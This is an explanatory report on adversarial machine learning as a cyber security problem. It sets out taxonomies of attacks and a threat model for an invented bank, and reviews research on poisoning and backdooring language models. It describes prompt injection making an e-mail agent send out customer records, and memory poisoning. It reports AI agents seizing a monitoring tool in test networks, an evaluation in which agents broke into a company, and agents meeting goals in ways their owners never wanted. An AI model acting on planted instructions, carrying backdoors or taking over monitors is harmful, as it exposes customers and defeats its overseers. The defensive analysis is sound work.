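# Adversarial machine learning as a cyber security problem: assurance, audit and mitigation

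## How attacks on machine learning differ from software flaws

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples, using a learning procedure written by a programmer. Banks use such models to flag fraud, mail providers use them to filter spam, and many companies now build products on large language models, which generate text. An attacker can compromise any of these systems by conventional means, such as stealing a password or breaking into the server. An attacker can also, without breaking in, send the model an input that it gets wrong or slip misleading examples into the data from which it learns. Anyone who runs an AI system has to deal with both kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),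 the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks on the learning and leaves break-ins to the existing catalogues of computer security.

### Models, queries and systems

Take a spam filter. Its developer collects old messages and attaches a label to each, spam or not spam. The model is a mathematical function f(x; θ) that turns a message x into a verdict. The symbol θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a simple filter may have thousands and a large language model many billions. Training is a search for the parameters that make the total error on the labelled examples as small as possible:

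θ* = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the i-th message, yᵢ is its correct label, and the loss L measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The developer usually checks the trained model on messages not used in training, then deploys it to judge new mail. A query is one input sent to the deployed model to get an answer. A language model learns in much the same way, except that the label is the next fragment of the text itself, and its input is usually called a prompt.

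Most attacks in this field target one part of that formula. Poisoning changes some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), or sometimes θ* directly. Evasion changes x and leaves θ* as it is. In model extraction, the attacker uses many queries and their answers to recover θ* or build a good imitation of f. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular pair was in the sum.

A machine learning model is usually one part of a larger system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses "model" for the parameters and "system" for the whole arrangement, including sensors, hardware, fixed rules and the software that prepares the input. The distinction matters because a flaw can arise where these parts meet. In the paper's example, most machine learning libraries prepare images with default functions that an attacker can exploit. Safer functions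 exist and are easy to use, but a model trained on images prepared in one way does not work well on images prepared in another, so changing a few lines of ordinary code can require substantial retraining.

### What the attacks do

Computer security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can get it, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues keep this division but call the first property "privacy", because researchers in the field use that word for both theft of a model's parameters and exposure of its training data.

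An evasion attack violates integrity. The attacker changes an input so that a trained model makes an error on it. For example, a spammer can reword an advertisement until the filter lets it through. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In images, the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model so that the finished model misbehaves. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter on users' reports, and a spammer opens thousands of accounts and marks junk as "not spam". The attack compromises the filter's integrity if it lets one advertising campaign through, and its availability if it makes the filter so erratic that people switch it off.

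A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a car park camera might read every number plate correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it reads as a resident's. This is also an integrity attack, and it is hard to find because the camera passes every test that doesn't include the sticker.

Model extraction and membership inference both breach confidentiality and can work through queries alone. In model extraction, a property website's rival might ask the site's model to value a hundred thousand invented houses, then train a copy on the replies. In membership inference, someone might query a model that a clinic built from its patients' records and work out from the answers whether a neighbour's record was among them.

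Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail telling an AI office assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all three security properties and under misuse, a fourth category they add for generative models to cover users who bypass a developer's limits. Prompt injection is hard to fix because the model receives the owner's instructions and the attacker's text in one stream.

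Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion, one of the older attacks on this list, to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and then to 2004, when two groups showed that an adversary could write messages to defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Poisoning research also began in security, with attacks on software that generated detection signatures for computer worms (2006) and on spam filters (2008). In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples. They used the gradient, which also guides training, to find which small change to an input would most alter the output. Szegedy's group showed that this method caused deep neural networks for image recognition to fail, and coined the term "adversarial example". The field grew as neural networks spread into many products.

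### Four differences, tested against ordinary software

The report by Musser and colleagues came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. It names four ways in which AI vulnerabilities differ from traditional software vulnerabilities. These are the considered views of specialists, who offer no measurements to support them and met before most companies had deployed a language model. The four differences still organise the subject well, although ordinary software is messier than the comparison suggests.

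The first difference is that a flaw in a model is harder to fix once someone has found an input that triggers it. A browser engineer can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code, correct them, and explain why the whole class of similar inputs is now harmless. A model has no such lines, and an engineer who trains it to handle one bad input learns rather little about how it will handle similar ones. Finding flaws in advance is difficult in both cases. A model's flaws arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict them before training is complete, and the range of possible inputs is too large to test. Nobody can test every input to a web browser either, and the definition of a vulnerability that Musser and colleagues borrow from conventional security already includes "unexpected interactions between systems".

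Vassilev and colleagues compare machine learning with cryptography, where designers can prove security under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. The comparison is a little unfair, since most everyday software has no security proof either, and much practical cryptography rests on the unproven assumption that certain calculations are hard. The difference in traceability remains, however. Failures can also be harder to reproduce in machine learning, although software faults that depend on timing present the same problem. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

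Second, a patch may require expensive retraining, or there may be no patch. Retraining for security can also make the model worse at its normal work. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, makes a model more resistant to attack but usually less accurate on clean inputs.

Many ordinary flaws also go unpatched, for example because the manufacturer has closed or a hospital cannot take a scanner out of service. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in processor design that researchers disclosed in 2018, is a close parallel. Software makers shipped workarounds, some of which slowed computers down, and owners of the affected chips could limit the data leak without removing its cause. Machine learning differs in what users should expect. A company that reports a bug in its database software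 can reasonably wait for a corrected version, whereas a company whose image classifier is fooled by adversarial examples should plan for some of them to keep working.

In security practice, remediation removes a flaw, while mitigation makes its exploitation less likely or less harmful, for instance by having a clerk confirm any payment that a model approves. Musser and colleagues expect AI developers to rely relatively more on mitigation and to leave systems with known vulnerabilities running more often. This seems right and is probably the most useful practical conclusion in their list.

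The third difference Musser and colleagues give is that a flaw may be short-lived or local. Some organisations retrain continuously on new data, and others adapt a central model separately on many devices, so an attack or a mitigation that works on one version may fail on another. This is the weakest of the four differences, because web companies also change their code many times a day and many conventional flaws exist only under particular settings. Better records would help with part of the problem. Musser and colleagues note that there is no standard way to track datasets and models along with their vulnerabilities.

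Retraining a model may well stop a particular recorded attack from working, but a defender has no good reason to expect it to remove the underlying weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and then use them successfully on a target they cannot inspect. Some perturbations also work across networks of different designs.

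The last difference is that it can be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues use the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether or not the wearer means any harm. Companies that check identities already face this problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, a US verification service, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. US prosecutors later described a man who wore wigs to get false driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. An honest applicant might wear the same wig, so it is unclear whether wearing one counts as an exploit.

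Musser and colleagues concede that this ambiguity is not unique to AI. The definition they adopt describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", so what counts as a vulnerability in any software depends on the policy. Conventional programs tend to have more of their policy written down, though. For example, nobody disputes that a login page must refuse a wrong password. The implicit policy for a face recogniser is something like "agree with a careful human", which gives a tester very little to check against. An organisation can reduce the ambiguity by deciding in advance which inputs the system must handle and which errors it will not accept.

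These differences are mostly of degree. The workshop participants did not think them large enough to justify separate procedures for AI vulnerabilities, but they warned against giving this work to an existing security team without extra training and resources.

If some flaws will remain, an organisation needs a more careful claim than that its system is "secure". Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as security under a given threat model. A threat model states who may attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. For the car-park camera, the claim might be that it misreads fewer than one plate in a thousand when an attacker can put stickers on a plate but cannot alter the training data. An assurance case is a written argument that links such a claim to its evidence. An audit is an independent examination of a system against stated criteria.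 An auditor of the camera would ask, among other things, who chose the stickers for the test.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Claims of this sort need a shared vocabulary, which NIST's taxonomy provides. The March 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks along five dimensions.

- The type of system is either predictive, meaning that it outputs a label or a number, or generative, meaning that it produces new text or images. In early 2025 predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications.
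- The stage of the life cycle is the point at which the attacker acts, during training or after deployment.
- The attacker's goal is the property to violate: availability, integrity, privacy or, for generative systems, misuse.
- Capability is what the attacker controls. For predictive systems there are six possibilities: training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment, or merely the ability to send queries.
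- Knowledge runs from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box covers the cases between.

White-box attackers are rare in practice. Testers study them because a defence that withstands someone with full knowledge should withstand the rest.

The six attacks fall into the scheme as follows.

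| Attack | Stage | Property at risk | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, or query access |
| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity; for generative models also privacy | Control of training data and later inputs, or of source code |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
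| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | All three, and misuse | Access to the prompt, or control of material the model reads |

The last column is the most useful starting point for a defender because it lists what to deny an attacker. The scheme also reminds defenders that attackers may use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

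### The 2026 draft and agents

The taxonomy's March 2025 edition was weak on agents, giving their security less than a page. Agents are systems in which a language model plans and then acts through other software, for example by browsing the web or running commands. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a public draft of the next edition, Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, which concentrates on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them. The draft keeps the hierarchy of life-cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and adds a separate index of attacks on agents so that a contract or test report can refer to a specific attack precisely.

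NIST calls the draft an "SI report" and writes of "agentic SI systems" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the technologies that the legal definition of artificial intelligence already covered, and agencies need not alter older documents. SI security and AI security are therefore the same subject in federal papers.

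AI agents do not fit neatly into the older categories because the damage comes from connecting a model's output to software that can take actions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described the problem in a January 2026 request for information. Agents share some risks with all software, such as faulty authentication. Other risks arise from combining the model with the software. An agent may read hostile data, as in indirect prompt injection, or it may run on a poisoned model. CAISI also included agents that harm security with no attacker present, for example by meeting a goal literally but in a way its owner never wanted. Adversarial machine learning does not cover that last case because it presupposes an adversary, and a security team that plans only from a taxonomy of attacks will miss it.

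NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, and the draft's categories may change before the final version. Until then, the March 2025 edition is safer to cite in a contract or audit plan.

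## Deciding which attacks to plan for

NIST's taxonomy lists more attacks than most organisations can afford to defend against. Threat modelling is the usual way to choose among them. A security team lists the assets it needs to protect, who might attack them and why, and what each attacker knows and can access. It then looks for the easiest route to each attacker's goal, ranks these routes, and decides where to put defences.

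Calderbrook, an invented bank, runs two AI systems. People who want an account photograph an identity document with their phone, and an image classifier scores the photograph as genuine or suspect. Calderbrook downloaded a general image model from a public website and fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on 400,000 past applications that its clerks had labelled. It retrains the classifier every quarter on new applications. Applicants learn only whether the bank has accepted their document, and clerks review the doubtful cases. The other system is an e-mail agent built on a language model that the bank rents from a supplier. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up records and sends replies that no clerk checks first.

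### Working through the steps

Customer records are the obvious asset to protect. The bank also needs to protect the 400,000 identity documents in the training data, which it could easily forget because its data scientists hold them. It could lose money through accounts opened in false names, and it needs customers to be able to trust e-mail from its address. The classifier file matters less because a rival could build something similar.

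The likely attackers include fraudsters who need accounts to move stolen money, thieves who want records to sell, and perhaps a dishonest employee. A stalker might only want to know whether a particular person has an account at the bank. An attacker's motive affects how much they will spend. A money launderer will pay for good forgeries, while the stalker probably won't spend much.

The next step is to describe what each attacker knows and can do. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) complain that threat models in machine learning usually cover only the model, not the system around it. At Calderbrook, a fraudster knows almost nothing about the classifier but controls the photograph. Anyone with an e-mail address can control some of the text the agent reads.

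To find the easiest route, the team can ask what a competent but lazy attacker would try first. That route may not involve fooling a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and others on the step that prepares images for a model. This step changed what the picture showed, so the system got the wrong answer even though the model labelled its input correctly. Calderbrook's system also resizes photographs before it scores them.

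The team might end up with the table below. The ranks are rough judgements based on the resources an attacker would need for each route and the harm it would do.

| Rank | Route | What the attacker needs | Harm | Where to defend first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An e-mail carries instructions that make the agent send out other customers' records (indirect prompt injection) | An e-mail address | Severe | Limit the records the agent can open and the addresses it can write to |
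| 2 | A stolen staff password opens the customer database or the training images | One careless employee | Severe | Stronger login, narrower staff access |
| 3 | A forgery, or a blurred or cropped photograph, gets past the classifier (evasion by hand) | A forged document and a few attempts | Moderate, but repeatable | A second check against official records, a limit on attempts |
| 4 | The downloaded image model has a backdoor | Control of the public file | Severe and hard to notice | Checks on where model files come from |
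| 5 | An algorithm searches for an adversarial example that the classifier accepts (computed evasion) | Many scored answers, or a copy of the model | Moderate | Withhold scores, limit attempts |
| 6 | Membership inference shows that a certain person's document is in the training data | An image of the document and detailed scores | Small for the bank | Withhold scores |

Some controls help against more than one attack. Withholding scores, for example, helps against both computed evasion and membership inference, and costs the bank almost nothing. The attacks also interact. A forgery that gets past both the classifier and the clerks enters the next quarter's training data labelled "genuine".

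### MITRE ATLAS

A team working from memory will miss attack routes, and MITRE ATLAS is the standard aid for finding them. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on AI-enabled systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of the data file from MITRE (2026).

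Most of the tactics also appear in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* identifies the two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker has to the model, from sending queries to holding its parameters, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

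Calderbrook's team can check its top-ranked route against each tactic, asking how a thief would find out that software answers the bank's mail and how the thief would get the records out. The release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", the route already in the table. They also list the poisoning of an agent's memory, which may be new to the team. An e-mail could plant text that the agent stores and acts on weeks later, while serving someone else. MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to map the risks of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that clears inboxes and sends e-mail. Much of that analysis should therefore apply to the bank's agent.

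*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends building scenarios from both ATLAS and ATT&CK, with ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the other steps, such as using a stolen password.

The most useful feature for ranking techniques is the label MITRE added in September 2025 to show how strong the evidence is for each one. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels describe techniques in general, so a "realized" technique may still be useless against Calderbrook.

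Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. ATLAS provides that vocabulary, but a team can still treat its 101 techniques as a checklist without thinking about the risks.

### How real attackers behave

Calderbrook's table puts computed evasion fifth out of six, although evasion is the attack that researchers have studied most. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. About half considered evasion. Some 63% tested on images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real machine learning systems. The argument for this research is that defenders should assume the worst, because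 nobody can rule out a powerful attacker in future. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that each paper is sound on its own, but they think researchers as a whole have lost sight of what attackers do, and they offer three case studies.

Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using models of the kind that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers normally can't tell which layer stopped them and may get different responses to the same post. The first layer also stops anyone who sends queries in rapid succession, as many published attacks require.

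The second case is a study of a phishing-page detector by Apruzzese and colleagues, which Vassilev and colleagues cite. Attackers had restyled the imitated company's name on 25 of the 100 evasive pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how any given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss an adversarial example that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

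The third case is a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries, the runners-up 343, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but this leaves out skilled labour, which may be most of the effort. The winners were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The dates exaggerate the winners' effort, however, because they had held back to watch their rivals.

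*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such a detector.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that attackers may not compute gradients, but points out that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This is the same search as one that uses gradients, but less well guided. A fraudster with unlimited attempts at Calderbrook's classifier could do it without any mathematics, which is a good reason to limit attempts.

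### How much access attackers get

Whether a published attack applies to a firm depends largely on what the firm lets outsiders access. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 industry AI practitioners between April and July 2023. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, and attribute inference, which works out a sensitive property of the training data.

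Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the respondents' systems. About 35% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for black-box evasion, a similar share for model extraction, and 37% for membership inference. White-box evasion was possible in only 4.1% of cases.

The mismatch was mostly in quantities. Thirteen of 16 poisoning papers assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and most took either very little or a great deal. Query limits followed the same pattern. No queries from outsiders were allowed by 36.5% of respondents, while 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000, the range many papers on black-box evasion assume.

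Poisoning is a concern for Calderbrook because it fine-tunes models made by someone else, as 48.1% of respondents did. Outsiders could not reach the training data at 71.6% of respondents, which makes poisoning seem unlikely, but an attacker who tampers with the original model doesn't need access to the bank's data. The table therefore ranks tampering with the original model above computed evasion.

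The survey is a limited guide. The respondents chose to take part, roughly a fifth left some key questions blank, and the figures above leave out employees and clients with inside access. Grosse and colleagues also did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is little help with an e-mail agent. Who has access to the agent is easy to determine anyway, because anyone can write to the bank.

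### When a robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily fool. In their 2025 conference paper, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue from a comparison of costs that most companies should not build one.

Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and p the share of its inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. A robust model gives up some accuracy, z. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The expected cost per input is then:

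- ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Setting these equal gives the largest loss of accuracy that the bank should accept:

z = pAcₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. In the paper's example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one percentage point. Robust models usually lose more than that. Training them can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which the formula leaves out.

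The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one in a thousand of Calderbrook's applications is an attack and the classifier is 95% accurate. If a wrongly rejected document and a successful attack cost the same, the bank should give up less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for robustness. But a wrongly rejected document might cost £20 of a clerk's time and a fraudulent account £1,000. At that ratio, the bank would break even at an accuracy loss of about 4.5 points, so a robust model could be reasonable.

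The argument's stronger point is that other measures are often cheaper. A company can restrict who gets a prediction, add hand-written rules, retrain the model often enough that an attack soon stops working, or have experts check a random sample of decisions. I would add little to that list for Calderbrook, but I would prioritize the random checks because they also let the bank estimate p, which it otherwise has to guess.

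Raff and colleagues make exceptions for two kinds of company, for which robust training appears to be among the most effective responses. The first has already suffered a break-in, so thieves may have its model or data and can mount white-box attacks. The second has to ship its model to users, as antivirus makers do, so a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer the product. Neither exception applies to Calderbrook's classifier, which runs on the bank's own servers, but the second would apply if the bank moved the classifier into its phone app.

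The paper is less convincing on poisoning, which it rates as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, with a probability near zero. These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they are hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly half of Grosse's respondents fine-tune outside models. The paper also reports that evasion succeeded at most 33% of the time when researchers tested attackers with imperfect knowledge, but those odds are still attractive to a fraudster who can try again.

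### What the incident records show

Few reports of such attacks existed in 2022. That August, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

ATLAS grew from 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 33 in September 2025. An undated page by EC-Council, a training company, gives the number as 57. Part of the growth comes from more systematic collection. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 20 new cases to a project whose contributors include JPMorganChase, Lloyds and several other banks.

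ATLAS includes demonstrations by researchers as well as real incidents, so these totals are not counts of crimes. When Raff and colleagues reviewed its cases, they dropped those with no independent account and those that relied on human effort alone, then added some well-known research attacks. Several of their final eight examples were academic exercises. Their criteria excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right about how attackers work, crude attacks like the one on Tay are the kind a company should expect.

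The record supports planning for attacks on AI systems, but it doesn't show that criminals have widely adopted the methods in the research literature. Some attacks are probably missing from it, because a classifier that accepts a good forgery raises no alarm. Reading the cases behind the "realized" techniques is more useful to the bank than following the total.

### Attackers who use AI

All these rankings depend on the resources an attack requires, and AI is changing that. In the discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said that engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious signature took more resources than computing an adversarial example. The phishing contest also suggested that attacks mainly require time and expertise. A model that can write and test code reduces this kind of work.

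*Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments on test networks in which AI systems imitated five known hacking groups (an APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a well-resourced attacker). In one of two scenarios, the imitators used 16 to 41 catalogued techniques per experiment. In eight of that scenario's ten experiments, every imitator independently took over the defenders' monitoring tool and used it to control the network. Defenders could not have traced that behaviour to any particular group. A test network is simpler than a working bank's network, so the results may overstate what such systems could do at Calderbrook. They are still a reason not to base a threat model on the habits of named groups.

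During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cheaper labour affects some rows of Calderbrook's table more than others. It helps with stealing passwords, writing persuasive e-mails and making forgeries, and it makes a patient search for adversarial examples more practical. It also raises p: if attacks rose from one in a thousand applications to one in a hundred, the break-even loss of accuracy in the earlier calculation would go from 4.5 points to about 32. But a fraudster with a capable assistant still can't use scores that the bank never releases, and the e-mail agent can't send records it has no permission to open. Calderbrook should therefore choose controls that remove access rather than ones that only make an attack laborious, and should revise its estimates of attackers' costs at least as often as it retrains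 the classifier.

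## Securing training data, model files and suppliers

Calderbrook downloaded a public image classifier, fine-tuned it and put it on the bank's own servers. An attacker can interfere at each of these steps. Malicious code in a package usually has to contact the attacker, so a network monitor may catch it. A backdoor in the model's parameters is much harder to notice because it has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

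| Step | What an attacker can do | Control | How failure shows | Standing of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Plant or swap examples | Hashes, a delay before use, filters | A hash mismatch, or nothing | Hashes are established; filters against poison are research |
| Label and store data | Change labels, copy documents | Narrow access, change logs, a second labeller for a sample | Labellers disagree; unusual downloads | Established |
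| Download a base model | Hide code in the file or a backdoor in the parameters | Safe file format, signature, backdoor scan | Odd network traffic for code; nothing for a backdoor | Formats and signatures are established; scans are research |
| Install packages | Publish a malicious release | Fixed versions, a waiting period, isolated machines | Unknown connections, misuse of staff credentials | Established |
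| Train | Alter the training code or the finished model | Restricted training machines, provenance records | The model doesn't match its record | Established for software, newer for models |
| Deploy | Replace the model or steal it | Signature check on loading, few copies, limits on outgoing data | A failed check, a large transfer | Established |

### Data from the web

Many large public datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M gives the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each developer downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that an image can change after the maintainers list it. Domain names expire, and whoever buys one decides what its old addresses return. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For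 $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of any one of the ten datasets they examined.

The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. The maintainers publish a hash for each item, and developers discard downloads that don't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Developers lose some good data because a picture's hash also changes when a website resizes it. Hashes also don't detect poison that was already present when the maintainers first collected the item.

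Datasets built from periodic copies of a whole site can also preserve malicious edits that moderators later remove. Wikipedia's moderators undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the site's official copying process takes articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back new text until moderators have had time to check it. Calderbrook could similarly wait three months before training on an application and exclude accounts found to be fraudulent in that time. This would keep some successful forgeries out of the data labelled "genuine".

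### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

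Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To score the attack, the team measured how much less predictable the model's output became when they added the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

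The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last row of this table shows what an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the training text, as Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2024.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
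| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Because poisoning takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, a developer cannot make it harder by collecting more data. Collecting more also means drawing on more websites, any of which might carry poisoned documents. Anyone writing a threat model for a large language model should therefore consider whether an attacker could get a few hundred documents into the training set. For text from the open web, an attacker probably could.

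The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data, bypassing web crawling and filtering. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Gibberish is also easy to teach a model to produce, and fairly harmless. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. It is unknown whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models or more complicated behaviour.

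### From web page to finished model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that Wikipedia, a target in earlier research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. Most training text comes from much broader collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The study therefore traces text that an attacker plants across many web pages, and introduces a way to measure whether it survives crawling, text extraction and filtering. Filters may already catch some of the poisoned text, but the rest could enter the training data in many different contexts.

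Some people already try to poison AI training data as a protest by running websites that serve generated text to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 564 distinct documents of this kind in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. This count isn't comparable with Souly's 250 documents, which all paired one trigger with one response, because text that a tool generates for each visitor need not train a model in any consistent behaviour. Its presence in an archive also doesn't mean that a model learned from it. Developers can't block such text with a list of known fingerprints, because the text can be new for each visitor.

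*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor in models that write computer commands would survive three stages of further training on clean data. One of the two backdoor designs survived in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the attack grew stronger with model size. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger. However, the measure of attack success was generous to the attacker, because an attack counted as successful if it worked once in 32 attempts.

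The poison made up 0.1% of the training data in that experiment, roughly 600 times the share in Souly's largest model, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive later training. The closest result is probably an older one by Zhang and colleagues. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that Zhang's gibberish backdoor lasted through later training at 0.001%, which is still about six times the share in Souly's largest model.

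### Poison in the fine-tuning data

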